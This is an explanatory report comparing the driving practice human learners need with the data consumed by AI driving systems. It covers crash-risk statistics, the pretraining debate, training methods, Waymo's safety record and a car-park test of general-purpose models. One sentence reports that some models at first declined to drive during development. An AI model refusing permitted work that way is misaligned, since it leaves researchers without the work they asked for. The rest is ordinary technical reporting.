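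Parents do some of the driving for learners by giving instructions from the next seat. Recordings of their drives are full of instructions to slow down before a turn, change lane or watch a particular car. Researchers call this "co-driving". *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver's license* describes a US National Institutes of Health study that followed 90 teenagers in Virginia with cameras in their cars. While they were learning, they had crashes and near misses about as often as adults did. In their first three months with a licence, the rate was eight times as high as in their last three months as learners.

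So 20 hours is a reasonable estimate for the second of the four meanings of "learn to drive", which is basic competence on ordinary streets with a supervisor ready to step in. Getting a British licence takes three to four times as long.

### Crash risk in the first months and years

The new drivers in Helman and Weekley's trial reported about 0.04 collisions per 1,000 miles in their first year, or one every 25,000 miles. They drove about 5,600 miles on average, so there was one collision for every four or five drivers.

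Simons-Morton and Ehsani conclude that crash rates fall fastest over the first six months and 1,000 miles of driving alone, then more slowly for years. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1,000 miles takes 33 hours. Including the time spent learning beforehand, a British driver has spent about 100 hours at the wheel by the time this rapid improvement slows. Drivers improve partly by getting better at noticing danger. Cycling UK's *Why does the Government need to introduce a form of Graduated Driver Licensing?* cites research in which new drivers needed about 1,000 miles before their bodies reacted to filmed hazards much as experienced drivers' bodies did.

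In Britain in 2024, 127 car drivers aged 17 to 24 were killed or seriously injured for every billion miles driven by that age group. The rate was 60 for drivers aged 25 to 29 and 25 for those aged 51 to 55. These rates combine the effects of age and experience, since most new drivers are young.

In the Virginia study, however, teenagers had crashes and near misses just as often at the end of their first year driving alone as at the start. An earlier study of 42 new drivers, which Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe, suggests one reason why results differ. About a third had few crashes or near misses from the beginning, and another third had many throughout the 18 months. Only the remaining third started badly and then improved sharply, after about six months. The smooth learning curve in larger datasets may therefore describe few individual drivers.

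Crash rates are also an imperfect measure of skill. Simons-Morton and Ehsani blame many beginners' mistakes on inattention, and the Virginia teenagers took more risks in daylight and on dry roads, when driving is easier. Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) found in *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* that new drivers reported changes in thrill-seeking as well as in skill. A machine would not be distracted by a phone or take risks to impress friends, so it might crash less often than a teenager even if it had only a teenager's skill.

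This may be why requiring more practice has had disappointing results. NHTSA says evaluations have found no relationship between the number of supervised hours a state requires and young drivers' involvement in fatal crashes. The evidence for making learners wait longer is somewhat better. Four of six evaluations that the Department for Transport reviewed found that a minimum learning period reduced collisions, by 5 to 33 percent.

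### Ninety-three thousand hours of other experience

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had 93,440 hours of experience by age 16 (16 × 365 × 16). Young children sleep more than eight hours a day, so the true number is probably closer to 80,000. Twenty hours of driving practice adds about one part in 4,700 to the higher figure.

Much of this experience is useful in a car. The learner can judge distances, tell whether an approaching object will hit them, make small, controlled movements with their hands and feet, and read road signs. They have crossed thousands of roads on foot and may have cycled in traffic, so they have some idea of how drivers behave. They can also guess that a child might run after a ball that has rolled into the road, even if they have never seen it happen.

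Evolution supplied some of the rest. Genes could provide a visual system that learns about objects quickly, a dislike of pain, and curiosity. They can't have prepared anyone for cars, which are far too recent. The human genome also has only about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain.

An experiment with a computer game shows how much this background knowledge matters. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple platform game to remove the clues people normally rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and turned the game on its side so gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction. People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised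 the main visual clues together, people took more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

A program that learned a smaller version of the game by trial and error was largely unaffected by most of these changes, because it started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters. People's advantage in the original game therefore came largely from what they already knew. People still learned the disguised game eventually, helped by knowledge the researchers could not remove, such as the expectation that objects keep existing when out of sight.

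### Hours, bytes and miles

It would be convenient to put the teenager's experience and the machine's on one scale, but none of the obvious units works well.

An hour of experience can contain a great deal or almost nothing, and a computer can go over the same hour many times. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, beats the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, partly by re-analysing old moves and planning ahead with a learned model of the game. This takes much more computing than one would expect from two hours of play. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks this extra practice should be counted. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important even if all but 100 of the games had taken place "in its head".

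Comparisons based on counting bytes depend heavily on the assumptions. By LeCun's method, a 12-year-old has taken in about 170 times as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train an early-2024 model. The LessWrong post makes two main corrections. It uses about 10 bits a second for each optic nerve fibre, based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas, instead of LeCun's 80, and a newer text collection of 40 trillion tokens, four times as large as his. The child's total is then 4 times the model's if one counts the text as a computer stores it, or 15 times if one first allows for how predictable text is. Byrnes adds that one should also count the images that current models train on.

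Blindness from birth doesn't prevent normal intelligence, as Byrnes also points out, but a child's visual experience probably matters more for driving.

Miles are no better a measure, because drivers learn much more from some than from others, and the kind of driving people do changes after the test. Helman and Weekley's learners did about 2 percent of their practice miles on motorways, but about 12 percent of their miles after the test. They did 13 percent of their practice with passengers in the car, and more than 40 percent of their driving afterwards.

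It seems fairer to give both learners a broad background and then count only their practice at the wheel. Byrnes and the post's author end up arguing about roughly this comparison.

### The dispute over "pretrained" teenagers

According to the post, driving lessons are fine-tuning after about 20 years of pretraining, so it is misleading to say that a person learns to drive in 30 hours. The machines in the usual comparisons start from random weights and have to learn what an object is while learning to drive. The post concludes that most of the apparent gap in sample efficiency between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons of this kind.

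Byrnes, whose diagram the post used to illustrate the gap, agreed in the comments that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with the driving data of a company such as Waymo, since the teenager also has years of life experience. But he argued that no known general-purpose algorithm can do what the teenager does, even with that experience. Such an algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then learn to drive real cars as well as a person in 30 hours with little instruction. If one existed, Byrnes wrote, somebody would surely have used it already, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

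The author answered that the remark about fine-tuning was meant for a more naive version of the argument, and agreed that a few ideas are still missing. The main one is how to train a world model that lets a system apply what it knows to new situations as it learns. But the author expected these ideas to resemble existing methods, and gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn from about two years of varied real driving to drive as well as a person.

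Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours if the machine drives day and night, and fewer than 400 if it drives as much as Helman and Weekley's new drivers. Either way, the machine would need at least five times as much practice at the wheel as a British learner, but less experience overall than a person has had by 16. Both sides agree that comparing only hours of driving practice is unfair and that today's AI is missing something. They disagree mainly about how unusual the missing part will be.

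Byrnes's argument that somebody would already have done it is weaker than the rest of his case. A system that learned in 30 hours to drive like a new teenage driver would be remarkable research but a poor product, since it would need a supervisor at first and then crash about once every 25,000 miles. A taxi company has to do much better, so it needs data on rare situations however quickly its system learns the basics. The lack of such a product is therefore only modest evidence that no suitable algorithm exists.

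The post also suggests that driving systems need so much data because the network in the car is small. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is about 4,700 times as large. Larger networks generally need fewer examples to reach the same performance.

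A commenter on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* objects that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, even an infinitely large network would need only about a tenth as much data as a smaller one, while the gap between networks and people is a factor of a thousand to a million. The saving depends on how much data the smaller network was trained on. With the constants used earlier for text, an infinite network could match a 32-billion-parameter network trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter with about a seventh of the data. If the smaller network had trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, the infinite one would need only about a hundredth. Developers do train small networks on unusually large amounts of data when hardware is limited, so size may explain more of the gap than the commenter suggests. It is unlikely to explain all of it, and a scaling law for text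 may not apply to driving.

### What the pretraining reply leaves unexplained

Very little of the teenager's 93,000 hours is about driving. A child who spent an hour a day in a car would have about 5,800 hours as a passenger by the age of 16, or 6 percent of the total. Most of what the learner uses on the road comes from walking, playing, watching people and handling objects. Calling this experience "pretraining" identifies the source of the knowledge but doesn't explain how the brain applies it so quickly to driving a car.

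The bigger difficulty is that today's general-purpose models have also had an enormous amount of pretraining. If having a lot of background experience were enough, such a model should learn to drive from a few tens of hours of practice. If it can't, either its experience is of the wrong kind or its learning method makes poorer use of that experience than a person's does.

AI models plausibly get the wrong kind of experience. A child chooses what to do next and gets feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pretraining mostly learns from what people wrote or filmed, which may not cover what the model gets wrong.

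Some experiments suggest that a system needs surprisingly little experience of acting once it has watched enough. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to predict the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of video. The researchers gave it the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours, but it still learned most of what it would have learned about the effects of those actions if it had been given them for all 2,500. Its training was a little like that of a teenager who spends years in the passenger seat before taking lessons. But all the video came from Minecraft, so the experiment doesn't show that a system can apply what it learned in one setting to another.

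Meta's V-JEPA 2 is closer to the teenager's situation, since it was trained on general video before its 62 hours of robot recordings. Those 62 hours are slightly less than the 70 a British learner needs, but moving objects around on a table is much easier than driving in traffic.

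## How much driving data do systems built for driving need?

The amount depends on how well the system has to drive. Engineers have taught a network to steer on ordinary roads with about as many hours of driving as a British learner gets, and a recent open driving policy does well in simulation after about 1,800 hours. Companies that run driverless cars have collected hundreds of times more, though none has shown how much of it was necessary.

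### Learning by copying a human driver

A driving policy is the trained network or program that turns what a car senses into steering, speed and braking. Most developers begin with imitation learning, which works roughly as follows:

1. A person drives a car that records its camera images, its speed and the path it takes.
2. The network receives the images from one moment and produces a planned path for the next few seconds, usually as a list of points.
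3. Training compares the plan with the path the person took and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer together.
4. On the road, a simple controller turns the plan into steering and braking, and the network makes a new plan several times a second.

This is an "end-to-end" system, because one network turns images into a plan. Older "modular" systems use separate programs to find the objects around the car, predict where they will go and plan a path. Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-driving cars* that engineers can inspect and replace each module, but an error in one carries over into the next. End-to-end systems avoid this, they write, but are harder to interpret and tune.

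A system trained to copy human drivers works well while the car stays where a human driver would have put it. Careful drivers rarely drift half a metre towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error therefore puts the car in a situation slightly different from those in the recordings, which makes another error more likely.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second on a ten-minute drive, or 6,000 in all. Each decision has a one in a million chance of being a mistake. If the policy always recovers at once, it makes an average of 0.006 bad decisions per drive. If the first mistake makes every later decision bad, the average is about 18, or 3,000 times as many. In general, with T decisions and an error rate of e, the expected number of bad decisions is about eT in the first case and eT²/2 in the second. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010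 that the expected number of bad decisions by a policy trained through imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task.

One remedy is to add examples of recovery. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau trained one of the first neural networks to steer a van. He altered the camera images so that the van appeared to be off course, then supplied the steering that would bring it back.

Imitation also treats the recorded path as the only right answer. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example with a person driving at 100 km/h. A plan that swerves off the road at full speed scores better than one that stays in the lane at 70 km/h, because it averages 0.9 metres from the recorded path, while the safer plan averages 18.75 metres.

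### Practising in a simulator

Reinforcement learning deals with both problems. The policy drives in a closed-loop simulator, where its actions change what it sees next, and a program rewards it for making progress and penalises it for collisions and leaving the road. The policy practises recovering from its own mistakes, and it can score well with a path that no human driver took. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends this because most developers still train on fixed recordings, although a car on the road operates in a closed loop.

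The simulator has to produce believable images of places the recording car never went. One method builds a three-dimensional model of a street from recordings and renders it from new positions. Another uses a learned world model to generate the next images directly. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with both kinds of simulator at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance equipment. The company then shipped the work in version 0.10 of its openpilot software, according to a companion post to the paper.

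Simulated practice can replace a good deal of recorded driving. In a lecture listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger described a driving policy that had 45 percent fewer collisions after extra training in re-created dangerous situations. Achieving the same improvement without that extra training would have taken about 14 times as much of the original training data.

Some developers train driving systems without any human driving data. In self-play, many copies of a policy share simulated roads and learn by avoiding one another. The simulator runs extremely fast because it gives each copy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. EMERGE lab, a research group at New York University, describes one such system that gained the equivalent of decades of driving experience per hour. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their version comes close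 to the best results on several planning benchmarks after training only on synthetic data.

Such a policy still can't interpret camera images. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) combined driving with vision by training a "teacher" with reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, then training a camera-based "student" to copy it. The student's vision came from general image models. With an extra search step for planning, the teacher scored higher on the nuPlan benchmark than a replay of the human drivers' actual driving. *DriveZero* used recorded drives to build the simulated traffic, but didn't train either model to copy a human driver's path.

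A system can learn to drive without any human demonstrations, but only after an enormous amount of simulated practice, which complicates the comparison with a teenager. Whether the system is a more efficient learner depends on whether simulated hours count. There is much the same dispute over AlphaZero's 40 million games.

### The driverless services of 2026

Waymo, Tesla, the London company Wayve and the Chinese company Baidu take different approaches to sensors and maps. Two of them rely heavily on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

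| Company | Main sensors | Detailed maps made in advance | Driving data | Driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | About 500,000 hours in a 2025 research study | About 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Tesla | Cameras | No | Recordings from customers' cars, total hours not published | Some rides in Austin from January 2026 |
| Wayve | Mainly cameras | No | Total hours not published | Announced London trials with Uber in 2025 |
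| Baidu | Cameras, lidar, radar | Yes | Total hours not published | Wuhan and several other cities |

Waymo's service is by far the best documented. It was open to the public in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later it was in 15 metropolitan areas, with 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu's service is also large, and by autumn 2025 it was providing about 250,000 driverless rides in its busiest week.

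When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to get past a blocked lane, for example, it can request help from a remote worker. The worker can answer its question or suggest a path, but the car continues to do the driving. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 such workers were on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That is far less supervision than a learner driver gets, but the system can still pass some of its hardest decisions to a person.

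The 500,000 hours in the table come from a study in which Waymo's researchers trained networks of different sizes to predict traffic and plan a path. More data and computing power kept improving the results, much as they do with language models. The study doesn't show how much data the company's deployed system needs. In January 2026, Elon Musk suggested a much larger figure for Tesla, writing that safe unsupervised driving takes roughly 10 billion miles of training data. At 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, or nearly five million times a British learner's practice. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver long before it had driven a tenth of that distance, so Musk's figure can't be a general minimum. It may be closer to what a system needs if it relies on cameras alone and has no detailed maps.

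Companies want so much data mainly because serious crashes are rare. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury about once every 4.8 million miles. A company would need to record nearly 500 million miles of human driving to capture the lead-up to a hundred such crashes, unless it creates the examples in simulation.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with those of people driving on similar streets in the same cities:

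| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

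These are Waymo's figures about its own cars, and the human rates used for comparison are partly estimates. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result.

An independent study supports the overall picture. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers at the insurers' institute reviewed 736 crashes reported to the US government between 2021 and 2024, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. For injury crashes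 alone, the difference was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. If anything, the method favours human drivers, because it counts only the human crashes that someone reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

The results varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. Waymo's more recent data show a similar pattern. About half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which the car in front can often do little to prevent.

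The human average in this comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive person would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human rates also leave out motorways, and deaths are too rare to compare reliably over the distance Waymo's cars have driven so far. Even so, within its service areas Waymo comes close to the strictest of the four meanings of "learn to drive", which is driving unsupervised on public roads as safely as people do.

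Nobody can make the same comparison for the other companies. IIHS points out that US law requires them to report crashes but not driverless miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Baidu has published some total distances, but outsiders don't have detailed crash reports for it like those published in the United States.

### 1,800 hours of driving and one day of training

In November 2026 KE:SAI, a research organisation that works on driving and robotics, released a driving policy along with everything needed to reproduce it. Its paper, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), describes a network with 68 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The network receives the front camera's current image and the one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, three "target points" that mark the route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The training data was about 1,800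 hours of public recordings, including about 1,650 hours from a dataset released by NVIDIA. Training took less than a day on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

In the AlpaSim simulator, this policy did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, which is about 150 times as many as this policy has. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving, 44 times as much as this policy was trained on. KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA probably selected those hours from more than a million.

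KE:SAI got this result largely by preventing the network from taking two shortcuts. The first is to copy the current speed. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed predicts its speed over the next few seconds very well. A network that relies on this brakes too late when the car in front slows down. The second is to steer towards the target points. This is easier than working out where the road goes, so the network learns to do it even when a point lies off the road.

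The remedy is to hold back the tempting information until the network has learned to manage without it, which KE:SAI does in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the network learns only to see. From the camera images, it has to draw a map of the scene from above and mark the objects around the car. It gets neither the speed nor the target points.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI adds a planner and tells it the car's speed. The network learns to drive in general, still without any target points to follow.
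3. In posttraining, the part of the network that learned to see stays fixed while the planner learns to use target points. Each point is missing 91 percent of the time, so all three are missing from 75 percent of the examples (0.91³), and the planner has to keep relying on the images.

Forks in the road cause a problem in the second stage. Some recorded drivers went left and others right, so a network trained to minimise its average error will predict a path down the middle. KE:SAI therefore used a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a path. This model can learn both routes and output just one of them.

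With the same amount of computing power, training in this order worked better than giving the planner target points from the start. The number of hours needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and two developers can build very different driving systems from the same recordings.

But the comparison with Alpamayo has weaknesses. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim, so its policy had some training on the simulator's images. Alpamayo 1 also has a broader purpose, since it produces an explanation of its decisions as well as a path. And KE:SAI's published comparison doesn't include Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model NVIDIA announced in June, which has 32 billion parameters and whose training included reinforcement learning.

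### From half an hour to 80,000 hours

KE:SAI's title echoes Wayve's 2018 paper "Learning to Drive in a Day", in which a real car learned to follow a lane by reinforcement learning. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. In its best run, the car learned in well under half an hour of driving, but the test road was a 250-metre stretch with no traffic.

An older experiment is closer to the teenager's situation. In 2016, NVIDIA engineers trained a network to control only a car's steering, using about 72 hours of recorded driving, which is almost exactly the amount of practice new British drivers report. The car drove on motorways and local roads in different kinds of weather, and the engineers described it as autonomous 98 percent of the time. Their formula counted each human takeover as six seconds of non-autonomous driving, so 98 percent means one takeover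 every five minutes.

| Learner | Hours of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve's car, 2018 | Under half an hour | Follows an empty lane for 250 metres |
| British learner | 70–74 | Gets a licence |
| NVIDIA's network, 2016 | About 72 | Steers, with a person taking over about every five minutes |
| KE:SAI's policy, 2026 | About 1,800 | Does better than Alpamayo 1 in simulation |
| Alpamayo 1 | 80,000 | Drives in simulation, with explanations |

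A British learner drives far better than the 2016 network after the same number of hours. KE:SAI's policy trained on about 25 times as many hours of driving as the learner, though less than a third of the 5,800 hours that a child might spend as a passenger. That factor is much smaller than the thousands or millions in Yann LeCun's comparisons, but the learner and the policy have passed very different tests.

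### What a good score in AlpaSim leaves out

AlpaSim rebuilds real places from recorded drives. When the driving policy acts, the simulated car moves, and the simulator renders what the cameras would see from the new position. The policy loses points for collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. This is a much better test than measuring the distance from a recorded path. In the AlpaSim challenge, a public competition, the policy also has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory and aim to produce ten plans a second, as it might have to in a real car.

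The test is also very short. NVIDIA's public dataset consists of 20-second clips, so even 5,000 scenes of that length would total only 28 hours, or 830 miles at 30 miles an hour. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about once every 246,000 miles. The scenes can be harder than average driving, which makes each mile more informative, but no score on a test this short can show that a policy is as safe as a human driver.

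The scoring itself can be wrong. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists several faults found during the competition, which NVIDIA runs with KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong. In one part of the competition, the organisers had not switched on the check for leaving the road. In some scenes, even following the human driver's path could count as a violation. In October the organisers corrected another error and recalculated the existing results. Small differences between policies' scores therefore deserve some caution.

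Driving policies can also do well on a benchmark by memorising the kinds of situation it contains. In another lecture listed by KE:SAI, Geiger presented Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator that introduces 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new scenarios. Leading policies did much worse on the changed routes. Some had memorised how to drive around particular obstacles and ignored new ones, whereas a teenager will avoid a sofa in the road even if they have never seen one there before.

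On a real car, lenses get dirty, cameras can be slightly misaligned, and brakes respond differently when wet. KE:SAI's November results come from benchmarks rather than road driving, but it has prepared a research vehicle to study such problems.

### Starting from a general-purpose model

Several teams have fine-tuned vision-language models for driving, which helps show whether general pretraining reduces the amount of driving data a system needs.

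*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, starts from a general model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers added one module that locates objects in three dimensions and another, with about 1.1 billion parameters, that plans the car's path. They trained the system in four stages:

1. They trained the module for locating objects while leaving the general model unchanged.
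2. They trained that module and the general model together on driving scenes, mixing in ordinary images and questions so that the model would not forget what it already knew.
3. They trained the planner to imitate recorded drives.
4. They improved the planner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving in ways that people preferred.

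The first stage gives the most direct evidence about what pretraining supplies. When the researchers left the general model unchanged, the system located objects poorly. They concluded that the model's existing representations did not directly provide enough information about three-dimensional structure. The general model could recognise a lorry, but it needed further training before the system could locate it accurately enough. This supports part of LeCun's view, although the model is small and much larger ones may do better.

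After all four stages, Qwen-Drive-1.0 scored 90.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a few seconds of each planned path without letting the model replan. The model's makers claim only "promising potential" for closed-loop driving in AlpaSim.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used much less driving data. They fine-tuned several general models on nuScenes, a public dataset whose training portion contains 700 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about four hours of driving. The models had to predict a human driver's path over the next three seconds:

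| Starting model | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 0.42 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.36 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.33 m |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 0.21 m |

The last model was twice as accurate as the first, although both were the same size and trained on the same driving data. The main difference is that the last model was trained with general reinforcement learning before it was trained on any of these drives. At first sight, this is strong evidence that better general training improves a model's driving, with far less than 20 hours of practice.

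But there are good reasons to doubt these results. The test measures only the distance from a recorded path, so a swerve off the road can score better than a safe change of speed. The best result, an error of about 27 centimetres after three seconds, also seems almost too good. A car in a city covers about 30 metres in that time, and the model had to predict its position from a single still image, without being told its speed. As KE:SAI notes about its own design, a single frame contains no information about motion. The result therefore needs an explanation, and a closed-loop test would be more convincing.

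However, KE:SAI's policy, a small specialised network, beat Alpamayo, which is built on a large vision-language model and had 44 times as much driving data. So general pretraining doesn't guarantee that a system needs less driving data, at least for the kind of driving that AlpaSim tests. It may help more in rare situations, where a system has to work out what is happening. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to take the same network with and without general pretraining, train both versions on the same few hours of driving, and test them in unfamiliar situations.

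### Moving to a new city or a new car

People adapt easily to new places and vehicles. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can rent a car in Madrid and drive it right away.

Some policies now do something similar in simulation. KE:SAI used the same weights on six benchmarks with different cities and cameras, and matched the best published policies trained by imitation alone. The OpenGigaflow policies learned entirely on CARLA's maps and did well on other planning benchmarks with no further training, though they are given the positions of other vehicles directly, so they don't have to adapt to a new camera. Yang and colleagues also tested their models on recordings from vehicles not in the training data and report good results, again measured by distance from the human path.

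On real roads, companies are more careful. On 8 July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a specialist at the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first with only its employees as passengers. By 2 September, less than two months later, it was opening the service to the public in three of the four, although mapping and supervised testing had come before the July announcement. Waymo also put specialists back behind the wheel when it moved its system to a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. A company with thousands of cars has good reason to test each change even if it expects everything to work, so these checks don't show that the system had to learn to drive again.

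In 2025 Wayve reported that its system, developed mainly in Britain, drove as well in the United States as it did at home after about 500 hours of additional American driving, collected over eight weeks. The system had to learn to drive on the right, handle four-way stops and turn right at a red light. Five hundred hours is little data for a company like Wayve, but it is about seven times as much practice as a British teenager needs to get a licence.

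## Can a general-purpose model drive a car with no driving training?

In September 2026 a general-purpose model drove a real car around a course of cones in an empty car park. It needed two attempts and moved at about a third of walking pace. Three other models tried the same course and none got halfway. Researchers have also tested general-purpose models in traffic simulators, in underground garages and on questions about road scenes, though the model had much less to do in most of those tests.

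### The car, the course and the controls

Ramabadran and colleagues ran the car park experiment, DrivingBench, with a 2022 Toyota Corolla. They are three technology workers from the San Francisco Bay Area who rented the car and came up with the idea over ice cream, according to Walford (2026), in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain’t Waymo*. Other teams had put language models in real cars before. Those models had either been through training on driving or passed requests to a conventional driving system. In DrivingBench the model itself chose the steering and speed, as follows:

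1. A small computer on the windscreen, made by comma.ai, films the road ahead with a narrow and a wide camera. It can also operate the car's steering, accelerator and brakes.
2. A laptop connects the car to the model through an ordinary agent application, such as OpenAI's Codex.
3. The model acts by calling one of three tools. "Observe" returns the latest images, the car's speed and steering, and the time left on the current command. "Set_motion" gives the car a new command, and "stop_now" brakes at once.
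4. A modified version of comma.ai's openpilot software turns each command into movements of the steering wheel and pedals. It doesn't choose where to go.

A "set_motion" command had a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of 0.5 to 3.5 metres per second, and a duration of 5 to 60 seconds. The model also had to give a reason in about thirty words. The reason had no effect on the car, but it helped the researchers work out why the model made mistakes.

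The course was a corridor 127 metres long, shaped like a backwards U. It had one left turn, then two right turns, and ended in a parking area of blue cones. A person sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake, and ended the attempt if the car left the course or was about to hit something.

Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation. The opening prompt explained the goal and tools and gave some general advice, such as staying in the middle of the lane and starting turns early. After a failure, the operator asked the model to reflect on what had gone wrong, then let it try again from the same starting position. Nobody changed the models' weights, so any improvement came from in-context learning. During development, some models at first declined to drive.

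As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the models therefore drove without task-specific training. They did get about a page of written advice, whereas a teenager learning to drive gets an instructor who talks throughout the lesson.

### Why the car keeps moving while the model thinks

Researchers have let general-purpose models control robots before, but the robot usually waited for each answer, which a car in traffic can't do. In DrivingBench, each command runs until its time is up or a new command arrives and immediately replaces it. If no new command arrives in time, the car brakes. If the car is moving at one metre per second and the model takes ten seconds to respond, the response is based on an image taken ten metres back.

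The first versions of the software tried to hide this delay. The model planned a path, given as a list of points in metres, a line drawn on the camera image or a chain of curves, and the software followed it. But the car passed the beginning of the path while the model was still planning. In one test the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model planned, and the software rejected a good turn because the car no longer lined up with the start of the turn. Moving the path to the car's new position stopped the rejections but only hid the delay better. The final version gives the model the time and the age of each image, and the model has to allow for the delay itself.

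The same trials led the researchers to replace metres with percentages, because the models were poor at judging absolute distances from a picture and curvature is even harder to judge. A steering percentage isn't visible in the picture either, but "observe" reports the car's actual steering on the same scale, so the model can compare it with the steering it commanded. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that two seconds after one of its commands, the steering had reached only about 1 percent. People get used to an unfamiliar car in much the same way, by turning the wheel and seeing what happens.

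Ramabadran and colleagues did not compare the versions in a controlled test, so their evidence for percentages is their experience during development. They also changed the software to respond to most commands the car can't carry out by doing the nearest thing it can, instead of rejecting them.

People spent several rounds fitting the controls to the models, which would probably have done worse with the first version. That isn't driving training, and carmakers fit their controls to human hands and feet too. Still, the results show how the models drove with controls adapted to them, rather than with those of an ordinary car.

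### Eleven attempts

| Model | Attempt | Progress | Duration | Commands | Share of time moving | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 49% | 1:18 | 8 | 85% | Drifted left at the first right turn |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 100% | 5:22 | 24 | 65% | Parked in the finish zone |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 9% | 0:41 | 3 | 45% | Crossed the cones at the opening left turn |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 10% | 3:10 | 4 | 15% | Same place |
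| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 45% | 4:20 | 8 | 27% | Turned too gently at the first right turn |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 | 8% | 0:35 | 2 | 35% | Drove into the cones at the opening left turn |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 | 11% | 0:49 | 3 | 39% | Same place |
| Grok 4.6 | 3 | 10% | 0:43 | 3 | 53% | Same place |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 6% | 0:28 | 3 | 42% | Crossed the cones at the opening left turn |
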